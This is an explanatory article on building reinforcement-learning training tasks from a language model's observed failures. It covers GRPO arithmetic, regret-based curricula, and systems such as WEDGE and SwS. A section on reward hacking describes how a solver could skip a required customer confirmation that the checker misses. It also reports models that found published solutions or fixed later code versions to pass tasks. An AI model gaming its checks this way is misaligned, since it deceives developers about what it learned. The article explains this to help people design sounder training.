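# Automatic generation of reinforcement learning tasks from observed model failures

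## Why a model's failures are used to make new training tasks

Failure-driven generation produces training tasks for language models that learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic score for each attempt determines how the model changes. A developer records what the model gets wrong, and a program or another language model uses that record to create new tasks. Training on these tasks changes the mistakes the model makes, and the cycle can repeat. The main systems date from 2025 and 2026. Some rewrite competition maths problems, and others write entire simulated applications for a model to work in.

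One reason to make tasks from a model's failures is that tasks are expensive to buy and to train on. For a newsletter post published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. The company Mechanize estimates that training on a task costs about $2,400 in computing. The other reason is arithmetical, because under a very common training method the model learns nothing from a task it always fails, but attempting the task still uses computing.

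### Training with automatic scores

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop to measure how well language models handle customer service. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The model must follow a written store policy and has 15 tools, which are small programs for tasks such as looking up an order or carrying out an exchange.

*VICT* (2026), a paper on assigning credit within long attempts, works through one of the shop's tasks. A customer has received a full-size keyboard with linear switches and RGB lighting, and a thermostat that works with Apple HomeKit. The customer wants to exchange them for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Assistant. The catalogue lists a clicky, full-size keyboard with RGB lighting, but it is out of stock, so the right exchange is the customer's fallback, a clicky,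 full-size keyboard with no backlight.

The shop is the *environment*, the program that holds the state, responds to the model's actions and supplies many tasks of one kind. The keyboard exchange is a *task*, which is one problem with a starting state and a way to score the result. The model in training is the *solver*, and one attempt, from the customer's opening message to the end of the conversation, is a *rollout*. A second language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the solver cannot see. At the end, the *checker* compares the database with the one final state that the task's author marked as correct, checks that the solver told the customer any required facts, and returns a score of 1 or 0. The *pass rate* is the share of rollouts that score 1.

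A good rollout needs several correct steps in a row. The solver finds the order, lists the keyboard variants, notices the stock problem, settles on the fallback and asks the customer to confirm. Then it must exchange both items in a single call, because the policy allows only one exchange per order. If it exchanges the keyboard alone, it can no longer exchange the thermostat. Yao and colleagues saw GPT-4o, the best model in their tests, make this kind of mistake.

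They used the shop only for measurement. Training adds an update step, in which software adjusts the solver's weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the update rule that matters most here, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. An older rule, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the solver, to predict what score to expect. GRPO drops that network. The solver attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*:

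advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the solver attempts the keyboard exchange eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. With only one success in eight, that success would get +2.65 and the seven failures −0.38 each, so a success gets a larger normalized reward when successes are rarer.

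The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) that the solver produced in an attempt with a positive advantage, and lowers it for attempts with a negative one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the solver picked the right keyboard but the attempt failed because it forgot the thermostat, GRPO makes both the correct choice and the omission less likely. This mostly evens out over many groups, since correct steps turn up more often in successful attempts. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of an action with a probability of 0.01. The usual limit of 20% removes any incentive to raise that probability beyond 0.012 in one update, so rare good behaviour becomes more likely only slowly, even when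 it earns the reward.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator of every advantage 0 and therefore the advantage itself 0. (Implementations often add a tiny constant to the denominator, which would otherwise also be 0.) The scores for this task then contribute nothing to the update, whether the solver nearly finished or never found the order. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, because every reward again equals the mean.

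### Tasks that the solver keeps failing

If the solver passes with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that a group of 8 contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. The table below gives this chance at three pass rates for groups of 8, 16 (the size in *DAPO*) and 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*).

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
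| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a pass rate of 1%, the solver learns from about one in thirteen groups of eight attempts, but the developer pays to run all thirteen. Larger groups can help, but they take proportionally more compute and do nothing for a task whose true pass rate is zero. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* that even when a group includes a success, the update at low pass rates is sparse and noisy because it depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed. Several people Barber and Denain consulted wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

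Repeating a failed task might still work if the model eventually improved enough in general to solve it. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) measured how often that happens. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, attempt 2,000 competition maths problems 64 times each, and it failed 147 of them every time. They then trained the model with GRPO on all 2,000 problems for 1,200 steps, testing it on those 147 during training with eight attempts per problem. The share of the 147 solved at least once rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and stayed there for the rest of training.

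That result comes from one small model on one collection, and there is also evidence against it. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model can learn to solve some hard coding problems rather suddenly, after hundreds or even thousands of training steps per problem. In a large mixed pool, no single hard problem comes up often enough for that, and the paper recommends aids such as a warm-up stage with denser rewards. Continuing to train on hard problems seems to be an option mainly for a developer who can concentrate on a few of them and give partial credit. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct attempt and the model's relative performance across training checkpoints. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems anyway.

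Several remedies change the training but leave the task as it is. *DAPO* discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, and samples more until the batch is full. Adding this filter to the system's other changes raised its score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, from 42 to 50 points. But the filter keeps the hardest tasks out of training, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out, proposing extra attempts at hard tasks instead. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary perfect attempt to every group. If a group has eight real attempts and all fail, each then gets an advantage of about −0.35, so at least one variant of GRPO can learn from total failure. However, this moves the solver away from everything it tried without indicating what to try next.

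Giving the model hints works better. Zhu and Han had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions to the 147 problems and showed the small model the opening steps. The small model solved 2.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts with no hint, 34.0% with a quarter of the solution, and 85.4% with all of it. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hint from a reference solution and one of the solver's own failed attempts. Su and colleagues have an analyser model write a short instruction for agent tasks that the solver mostly fails, and report relative score gains of 7% to 58% over plain GRPO. Each of these methods needs a worked solution for every task, or a model that can produce one.

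Making new tasks takes another route. It sets the failed task aside for the moment and builds neighbours that the solver sometimes passes. *Asking the Right Questions* (2026) sorted the most useful "stepping stones" for 100 hard maths problems into five kinds:

- the same problem with smaller numbers
- a special case
- a general formula in place of a particular value
- a step that has to come first
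- a differently structured problem that uses the same trick

Similar tasks can be made for the shop. One is a special case in which the order contains only a keyboard. Another covers a step that has to come first, asking which clicky keyboards are in stock. A third uses the same method on a different product, exchanging a desk lamp for a customer who has a fallback preference. If the solver passes such tasks a third of the time, it can learn something from nearly every group of eight attempts.

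Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, show how a language model can adjust a problem's difficulty. Their "teacher" model writes a programming problem and receives sample solutions and the pass rate over 32 attempts. It then makes the problem easier if every attempt failed, or harder if the pass rate is above 65%. For example, a problem asking for the number of dice combinations that add up to a total had a pass rate of 87.5%, which fell to 25% when the teacher capped the number of dice. They also found that using more existing problems did little by itself, as training on 81,000 levelled off early, much as training on 25,000 did. Training on the 25,000 plus 20,000 generated problems gave better results than training on the 81,000 on most coding measures.

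Whether practice on a similar task carries over to the original depends on how close the two are, and nobody has a general rule for how close they must be. *RL Grokking Recipe* warns that adding loosely related families of problems does not reliably smooth learning and may not help.

### The common loop

The systems differ in detail, and some skip a step, but most fit one loop:

1. Collect attempts. The solver tries a set of tasks several times each, and the system keeps the full rollouts as well as the scores.
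2. Diagnose. A script, a language model or a person works out what went wrong.
3. Generate. A program or a language model produces new tasks aimed at that weakness.
4. Check. Automatic tests confirm that each new task has a solution and that its checker recognises one.
5. Filter by difficulty. The solver tries the new tasks, and the system drops those it always fails or nearly always passes.
6. Train on what remains.
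7. Test on tasks that played no part in the steps above.

*SENTINEL* (2026) runs the loop continuously. It keeps adding tasks that target the solver's failures to the training pool, and the solver's new failures guide the next tasks. In their experiments, Sancaktar and colleagues instead collected attempts from the teacher model, set to reason less, so the generated problems reflect that model's weaknesses rather than the solver's.

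Failures need to be diagnosed because a score of zero doesn't show what went wrong. In the keyboard exchange, as *VICT* points out, choosing the out-of-stock model, misreading the fallback preference and leaving the thermostat off the list all score 0, yet each calls for different practice. Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed GPT-4o rollouts by hand. Of the 36 that were the model's fault, about 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer, 25% a wrong decision under the store's policy, and 19% a request with several parts that the model left unfinished. The other four failures came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. A generator that treated those four as model failures would build training tasks around faulty instructions. Because a task itself can be at fault, one of Barber and Denain's interviewees distrusted any task with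 a pass rate of zero unless a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

Systems differ in how much the generator may change. The narrowest change only the settings of a program that people wrote. A task generator for the shop might have settings for the number of items in an order and the share of products out of stock, and the loop would raise whichever one gives the solver trouble. Other systems write individual tasks inside a fixed environment, such as a new customer, order and correct final state for the same shop. *SENTINEL* does this for models that use tools, and SwS does it for reasoning problems in areas where a model is weak. The most ambitious systems also write the environment, including its database, tools, rules and checker. If a solver kept mishandling dates, a language model might write a hotel booking environment for it to train in.

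The wider field uses a similar division. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) separates "difficulty-driven" change, which adjusts how hard the tasks are, from "scaling-driven" change, which adds new scenarios or structures. It also distinguishes environments written as code from those in which a neural network imitates a real environment's responses.

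### Reward hacking and narrow learning

How much such a system has achieved depends on what people still had to supply and whether the solver learned the intended skill or only the quirks of whatever produced and scored its tasks.

A program that automatically generated a thousand new exchange tasks for this shop would still rely on work done largely by hand. Yao and colleagues designed the database layout, the tools and the policy themselves. GPT-4 wrote code to fill the database, and people fixed the bugs. People then wrote the customers' instructions and revised them through trial runs until only one outcome was possible. They also rechecked the tasks that a model rarely or never passed in more than 40 runs.

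*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from the checker without doing what the task was meant to require. In the shop task, the policy requires the solver to get the customer's confirmation before an exchange, but the checker examines only the final database and the facts in the replies, so a solver that never asks can still score 1. An attempt that the checker wrongly accepts is a *false positive*. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It slightly inflates a benchmark score but does more damage in training, because GRPO reinforces whatever the successful attempts have in common, and skipping the question takes fewer steps. The people who spoke to Barber and Denain consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One described models that searched for a published solution or looked up later versions of a code repository, where the bug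 was already fixed.

A high score for a failed attempt is also a different problem from a score too weak to learn from. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a robotics paper, separates the two by comparing the scoring model's judgement of success with actual success. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as scorers mainly because the robot found behaviour that looked like progress. The paper's own scorer more often identified failure correctly but gave rewards too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

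*Narrow learning* can happen even with a perfect checker, because the tasks may share regularities that the real work lacks. Suppose the solver mishandles fallback preferences, and the generator responds by writing 500 exchanges in which the customer's first choice is always out of stock. The solver can learn to go straight to the fallback. It would then complete every one of these tasks correctly but send the wrong keyboard to a customer whose first choice is in stock.

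When Yao and colleagues removed the store's policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its pass rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could do. On the benchmark's airline tasks, where the rules are more unusual, the same change cut the pass rate from 33.2% to 10.8%. The experiment did not involve training on these tasks, but it shows that a solver could score well on the retail tasks without learning to read a policy.

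The usual safeguard is a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that developers keep out of diagnosis, generation and training and use only to measure the result. The source of those tasks affects what the test can reveal. Zhu and Han tested their models on 200 problems from the same collection as the training set, with no overlap, and on separate benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO on the 2,000 training problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 200 problems from 47.5% to 68.6%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose only from 23.2% to 26.7%, and its score on AIME 2026 fell from 22.1% to 21.3%. The AIME contests are harder and have few problems, so narrow training may not explain the whole difference, but testing only on the 200 problems would have missed it. Test tasks from a different source still won't expose reward hacking if the checker stays the same, because a solver that has learned to skip the confirmation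 will pass the airline tasks as easily as the shop tasks.

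## Changing a task generator's settings where the model fails

Researchers used the narrowest approach, changing only a generator's settings, before they used language models as solvers. They tried it with simulated robots and with small neural networks that steered a marker through a maze. The settings included the friction of a floor and the position of each wall. Each choice of settings produced one task, which this literature calls a *level*.

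An early method, domain randomisation, draws the settings at random, regardless of how well the solver is doing. It seldom produces structured tasks, since blocks scattered over a grid rarely line up into corridors. Another method, minimax training, uses a second network to choose the settings and rewards that network whenever the solver does badly.

### Regret

A generator rewarded only for the solver's failures can make tasks impossible, for example by walling off the goal in a maze. The solver then scores 0 whatever it does and learns nothing, for the same reason that GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight failures. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, saw this happen with a simulated hopping robot. The generator could apply forces to the robot's joints, and the researchers raised the generator's strength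 over the first 300 iterations of training. Once the generator had full strength, the solver's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

An older system called POET avoided impossible levels by discarding those on which the robot's score fell outside a fixed range, 50 to 300 in its walking environment. A person has to choose that range. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues propose, uses a second agent instead. Both agents attempt each level, and the generator's reward is the difference between their scores, or *regret*:

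regret = second agent's score − solver's score

The second agent, like the generator, is trained to increase the regret, so both work against the solver. The table uses three invented levels to compare regret with a reward based only on the solver's failure.

| Level | Second agent | Solver | Reward for failure alone | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
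| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

If the generator is rewarded only for the model's failures, its best choice is the impossible level, because a reward of 0 is higher than −0.2. If it is rewarded for regret instead, its best choice is the hard but solvable level, and the other two levels earn no reward.

Regret is defined by comparing the solver with the best possible play, which the second agent only approximates. A solvable level that defeats both agents has a measured regret of 0, just like an impossible one, so the generator is not rewarded for offering it until the second agent improves. If faster solutions score higher, regret also favours small increases in difficulty, because the second agent scores most on easy levels and the largest regret therefore comes from the easiest levels that the solver still fails. Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium,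 where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the solver has the smallest possible worst-case regret. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach an equilibrium.

The solvers were tested on human-designed mazes that never appeared in training. On one called Labyrinth, the PAIRED solver reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for the solver trained with minimax and 0% for the one trained on random levels. On a harder maze, called Maze, the PAIRED solver succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two never did. Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so 18% is nine successes.

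PAIRED's generator is hard to train because it places many blocks before it receives any reward. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the generator with small random edits to existing levels. Its method, ACCEL, starts from empty rooms. It trains the solver on levels with high estimated regret, then adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, and keeps the edited level only if its estimated regret is also high. ACCEL estimates regret from how far the solver's results exceed its own predictions, so it needs no second agent. On mazes of 51 × 51 cells, far larger than those in training, ACCEL's solver succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for the next best method, which selected high-regret levels from random ones. ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, and it needs a simple level to start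 from, which some environments may not have.

### Difficulty settings for language models

For language models, *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators written by people, each with its own checker. The generators cover subjects including algebra, logic, graphs and games, and have settings such as the degree of a polynomial or the number of nodes in a graph. In one experiment, a small model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and finished with a higher score than a model that saw all word lengths from the start. Gains outside the library varied. Training on the library's mathematics tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B's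 only from 45.1% to 46.2%.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to 400 hand-built environments. Each environment has a numbered difficulty scale. In sorting, for example, a higher number means a longer list. Training starts at difficulty 0. When the solver gets at least 90% of the hardest current tasks right, the maximum difficulty rises by one, and the easiest tasks eventually drop out.

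They compared this rule with fixed ranges on sorting and multiplication. With difficulties of 0 and 1 only, the solver mastered every task, and eventually no group of attempts contained both a success and a failure. With a range from 0 to 100, most tasks were at the wrong difficulty, and learning was slow. No single fixed range would have suited the whole collection, because when they trained on 256 environments together, the maximum difficulty after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12 across environments.

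Solvers trained on more environments also did better on 50 environments they had never seen, with performance rising at each step from 1 to 4, 16 and 256 training environments, even though a single environment can produce unlimited tasks. Training on all 400 environments raised a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points and used more than three times the computing. The two training runs differed in both their tasks and their difficulty rule, so the gain may come more from the new tasks than from adaptive difficulty. *TRON* (2026) extends the approach to questions about images, with 520 environments.

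These rules adjust difficulty based only on the pass rate, along a scale that a person designed. They make tasks harder when the model succeeds but don't use information about what went wrong.

### A model that resets its own grid world

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the solver a breakdown of its own failures and let it choose the generator's next settings. The solver is Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each task is a square grid with holes and several markers, called agents, and the solver must write out a path that takes each agent to its own goal. Agents must avoid the holes and may not share a cell or swap places, but they can wait one turn to let another pass.

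The checker is ordinary code that applies eight rules and gives an accuracy score of 0 if a plan breaks any of them. A valid plan scores 1 if it costs the same as the best solution and less if it costs more, with a minimum of 0.3. A valid plan that costs twice as much as the best solution scores 0.65. The training reward also includes a penalty for long answers.

The generator has three settings for each map size:

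- the share of the training tasks that have this size
- the fraction of cells that are holes, from 0 to 0.5
- the share of tasks in which at least one agent has to wait to avoid a collision

There are eight map sizes, from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, so the solver controls 24 numbers. Each round has three steps:

1. Train. The generator produces 4,000 tasks with two agents each, and the solver trains on them with GRPO.
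2. Test. The solver attempts a fixed set of validation tasks, and software counts its failures by map size and type, such as collisions, holes and unreadable answers.
3. Redesign. The solver receives these counts in a prompt and writes the settings for the next round.

The experiment ran for three rounds, the first with random settings, so the solver redesigned the generator twice.

Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the redesign prompt. The best one included the failure counts, written guidelines, the earlier settings with their results, and how far training had progressed. Some additions made the result worse. When the earlier settings included the random ones from the first round, the solver's next settings stayed close to those. Adding the solver's own summary of its earlier reasoning moved a prompt from second place to fifth, because the solver then followed the summary rather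 than the new failure counts.

With the best prompt, the solver cut back on tasks that were still too hard. It gave 10 × 10 maps only 5% of the data in its first redesign and 3% in its second. In the second, it also raised the share of 7 × 7 maps from 15% to 17.5%. The solver left most other map sizes unchanged. With weaker prompts, it tended to put more holes in larger maps regardless of the failures, and to rewrite almost every setting. One such rewrite added holes to the small maps, and the solver got worse at them. The cuts to hard tasks under the best prompt were partly due to the guidelines, which included an instruction to master simpler tasks before moving to harder ones.

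Training used only two agents, while the main test used three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid plans.

| Training | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.8 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GRPO on one random set of settings | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| GRPO, with the base model as designer | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| GRPO, with the current solver as designer | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
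| The same, with full training details in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on random settings. With three agents, this added about 26 percentage points, and redesigning the settings added another 11. With five agents, redesign added under 4 points, or 32 more valid plans out of 900 tasks. Redesign can also produce a slightly worse solver than random settings do, as it did when the prompt described the training algorithm and reward in detail.

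That makes the choice of prompt important, and Chen and colleagues compared the six prompts on the same three-to-five-agent tasks they used for the final results. These tasks were therefore not fully held out. The redesign method had several chances to do well on them, while the random settings had one, and the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. The 11-point gain is probably somewhat inflated, though 135 extra valid plans out of 1,200 would be a large difference to get by luck.

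The paper also claims that the method beats carefully designed curricula and that the small model is a better designer than much larger ones, but the experiments test neither claim. The only fixed training programme used random settings. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and Kimi K2.5 were tested only as solvers, without training on the test tasks. Kimi K2.5 did best, with 46.2% valid plans with three agents and 13.5% with five. The small model outperformed them after thousands of practice tasks, which is little evidence that it would choose better settings than they would.

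The experiment's only other designer was the base model, the same 4-billion-parameter model before any training. It did worse than the current solver with three, four and five agents. In its first redesign it dropped all maps larger than 6 × 6, and in its second it gave each of the larger sizes only about 9% of the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the tasks improves the model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses. That is possible, but both designers received the same kind of failure counts, and the trained one may instead have become better at reasoning about grids. Having each model design for the other's weaknesses would help separate the two explanations.

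### Finding out which settings matter

*FROM FAILURES TO LEARNABLE WORLDS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes WEDGE, a system that tries to discover the relevant factors from failures. The grid world's designers had instead decided in advance that map size, holes and waiting mattered. WEDGE works with ProcTHOR, a program that generates simulated houses. The task is to find an object of a named kind, such as a mug.

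WEDGE first runs the solver on a set of diagnostic tasks. It picks 15 successes and 15 failures and describes each with a fixed list of measurements from the simulator, such as the number of rooms, the distance to the target and the number of doors on the way. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then proposes features that might separate the failures from the successes and writes a short Python function to calculate each one. One feature is the *blind-path ratio*, the fraction of the shortest route that the solver must travel before the target comes into view. If the route is 12 metres long and the target becomes visible after 9, the ratio is 0.75.

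A plausible explanation isn't enough for WEDGE to use a feature. Each one has to pass four tests on the whole diagnostic set:

- The function works for at least 95% of the tasks, and its value varies between them.
- Its rank correlation with every feature already accepted is below 0.85.
- The solver's success rate differs by at least 10 percentage points between the third of tasks with the lowest values and the third with the highest. The difference must be statistically significant. Thresholds calculated on 70% of the data must also give a gap of at least 5 points, in the same direction, on the other 30%.
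- It improves a simple statistical prediction of success beyond what the accepted features achieve.

If a feature fails, the language model gets a new sample and tries again. Repeated attempts make it more likely that some feature passes by chance, which is a good reason for the check on the remaining 30%.

WEDGE then selects the accepted feature with the largest gap in success rates. It builds tasks by moving the target, changing the starting point or generating a new house, and keeps those whose value for that feature falls in the range where the solver does badly. The solver attempts each remaining task five times, and WEDGE keeps the tasks with two or three successes.

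Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three solvers. DD-PPO, a navigation model they named after its training algorithm, continued to learn by reinforcement learning. Uni-NaVid learned by imitating its own successful runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash received worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. DD-PPO's main weakness was a target visible from few places in its room, with a gap of 28.5 points in success rate. The main weakness of the other two was the blind-path ratio, with gaps of about 37 points.

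The table gives success rates in ProcTHOR. "Hard tasks" are chosen for past failures or low success, without using the features.

| Solver | Before | Random tasks | Hard tasks | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.7 | 44.3 |

Only the DD-PPO row is directly relevant to reinforcement learning. In that row, the hard tasks, on which the solver succeeded least often, were barely better than random ones. WEDGE's first round added 3.3 points, and the second added almost nothing. The Gemini result is much weaker evidence because its test had only 300 tasks, and the first round's gain was about eight tasks.

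An ablation with DD-PPO measured how much the final filter adds to targeting the weakness. Training on all 4,215 tasks that matched the weakness gave a success rate of 84.4%, and training on only the 668 that also passed the five-attempt filter gave 85.4%. So most of the gain came from targeting the weakness. Filtering added one percentage point and cut the training set to about a sixth of its size.

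Another ablation, with Uni-NaVid, gave less favorable results. This solver started at 51.6% and fell to 46.6% after random practice. Existing tasks that matched the weakness gave 49.2%, newly generated ones gave 51.3%, and the two together gave 54.5%. Each source alone therefore did better than random practice but did not raise the solver above its starting score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop with random practice to the move from HM3D, the collection of indoor environments on which Uni-NaVid originally trained.

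Two of the solvers were also tested on HM3D without further training there. After two rounds in ProcTHOR, Uni-NaVid's success rate on HM3D rose from 69.2% to 73.4%, and Gemini's rose from 57.9% to 64.2%. Practice on hard tasks left Uni-NaVid's rate at 69.0%. The gains are some evidence against narrow learning, since HM3D's environments did not come from the generator that produced the practice tasks.

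The four tests show only that a feature is correlated with failure. For instance, a target that is visible from few places might also be small, and its size might be the real difficulty. DD-PPO improved most on small objects such as bowls and alarm clocks. The training result is better evidence that the diagnosis was useful, even if it didn't identify the exact cause.

Finding the features took only about ten language model calls per solver. Most of the compute went to the trial attempts and the training, which together took about one GPU-day per round for DD-PPO. Zhang and colleagues needed 21,000 attempts to find the hard target positions with the features, and 42,000 to find the same number without them.

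### What the settings cannot express

In both experiments people wrote the generator, the rules of the task and the checker, so the system can only target weaknesses that the generator's settings cover. Chen and colleagues' solver receives a count of its unreadable answers, but none of the 24 numbers it can set produces practice in writing readable ones. It can set these numbers to produce more tasks that require waiting, but not a long corridor in which two agents meet head-on. The prompt also forbids adding a third agent, though the main test uses tasks with three or more agents. This restriction is deliberate because the experiment studies generalisation, but a developer who wanted the best possible solver would remove it.

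WEDGE has more freedom because it can combine measurements in new ways, but it still can't find a weakness that none of its measurements reflects. Its list covers layout, visibility and distance but not lighting or object colour, so if a solver failed mainly in dark rooms, the language model would have no direct way to describe the problem. Similarly, a generator for the online shop that controls only order size and stock couldn't create practice in interpreting an ambiguously worded fallback preference until somebody noticed the problem and added a setting for it.

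The model that chooses the settings cannot change the checker. In the grid world, it outputs only numbers, which software forces into the permitted ranges. The eight rules and the validation tasks stay the same, so choosing easy settings would not inflate the solver's validation results. In WEDGE, the language model writes code, but the code only measures features of tasks. The simulator still decides whether the solver found the object, so a bad feature can waste computation or lead to unhelpful practice, but it can't make a failed search count as a success.

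A human-written checker can still have a gap, which would affect every new task, and changing the settings could make the gap easier to exploit. But people have only one checker to inspect, and it does not change from round to round. In some later systems, a language model writes each environment from scratch, so each one needs a new checker. Before building their 400 environments by hand, Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write whole environments. They found it hard, without human intervention, to ensure clear instructions, valid and varied tasks, and checkers that could handle the range of answers a solver might give.

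## Writing maths problems from the ones a model keeps failing

A language model can write a maths problem on almost any topic, so researchers don't have to predict a solver's weaknesses and build a setting for each one. The hard part is getting a correct reference answer for each new problem, which a maths checker needs to compare with the solver's final answer. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, describe a system that writes problems based on a solver's failures and uses a second language model to answer them. They tested it mainly on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 32B).

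### Which problems count as weaknesses

SwS starts with 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning on existing problems. Models up to 7B trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, and larger ones trained on 17,545 harder problems. The solver attempts each problem eight times per epoch (one pass through the collection), and SwS records its accuracy. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50% and trends downward across epochs. The table applies this rule to four invented problems.

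| Correct attempts out of 8, by epoch | Weakness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2, 1 | Yes | Always below half, and falling |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | No | Improving |
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | No | Above half in the first epoch |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | Flat, so not falling |

The last row is odd because Liang and colleagues say the rule catches problems that the solver consistently fails, but their published formula requires a negative slope, and a flat line at zero has a slope of zero. Their code may treat this case differently.

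The preliminary training removes uninformative failures. Before this training, a base model fails many problems because it isn't used to answering in the required way, and a little reinforcement learning soon fixes that. Liang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the base model on human-written solutions, but it then did worse on the training problems. After the preliminary training, the rule picked out 915 problems for the 7B model and 1,905 (11% of the collection) for the 32B model.

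### From failed problems to new ones

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, lists the mathematical concepts in each failed problem. It doesn't read the solver's failed attempts, so a solver that misapplies a theorem gets the same kind of practice as one that drops a minus sign on the same problem.

Software then recombines the concepts within one topic, such as geometry or number theory. It draws a first concept at random, favouring common ones, and adds others that often appear alongside it or have a similar meaning. Without this preference for related concepts, the combinations would often make no sense as a single problem.

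The number of new problems for each topic follows the topic's failure rate:

topic's share = topic's failure rate / sum of all topics' failure rates

Suppose there are 40,000 problems to divide among three topics, and the solver's failure rates are 30% in geometry, 15% in algebra and 5% in number theory. The rates add up to 50%, so geometry gets 30/50 of the problems, or 24,000. Algebra gets 12,000 and number theory 4,000. The split doesn't depend on the size of a topic or the overall level of failure, so rates of 3%, 1.5% and 0.5% would give the same result. SwS uses these shares to divide a million first drafts, and again to divide the 40,000 problems it keeps for training.

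Llama receives a set of concepts, the topic and an instruction to aim for competition level. It plans how to combine the concepts, then writes the problem. The prompt rules out proofs, multiple-choice questions and multi-part problems because the checker needs a single answer to compare.

### Four filters

The drafts go through four filters:

1. Format. SwS removes any multiple-choice, multi-part or proof problems that the generator wrote anyway.
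2. Quality. Llama and a second model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rate each problem several times as bad, acceptable or perfect, on criteria that include factual accuracy and whether it has a solution. A single "bad" rating eliminates a problem, and it also needs enough "perfect" ones.
3. Agreement. A model trained for long reasoning answers each problem several times. Its most common answer becomes the reference answer if it makes up at least half of the responses. QwQ-32B did this for the 32B solver, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B for the smaller ones.
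4. Difficulty. The solver attempts each problem, and SwS keeps those on which its accuracy is between about 25% and 75%, or two to six correct attempts out of eight.

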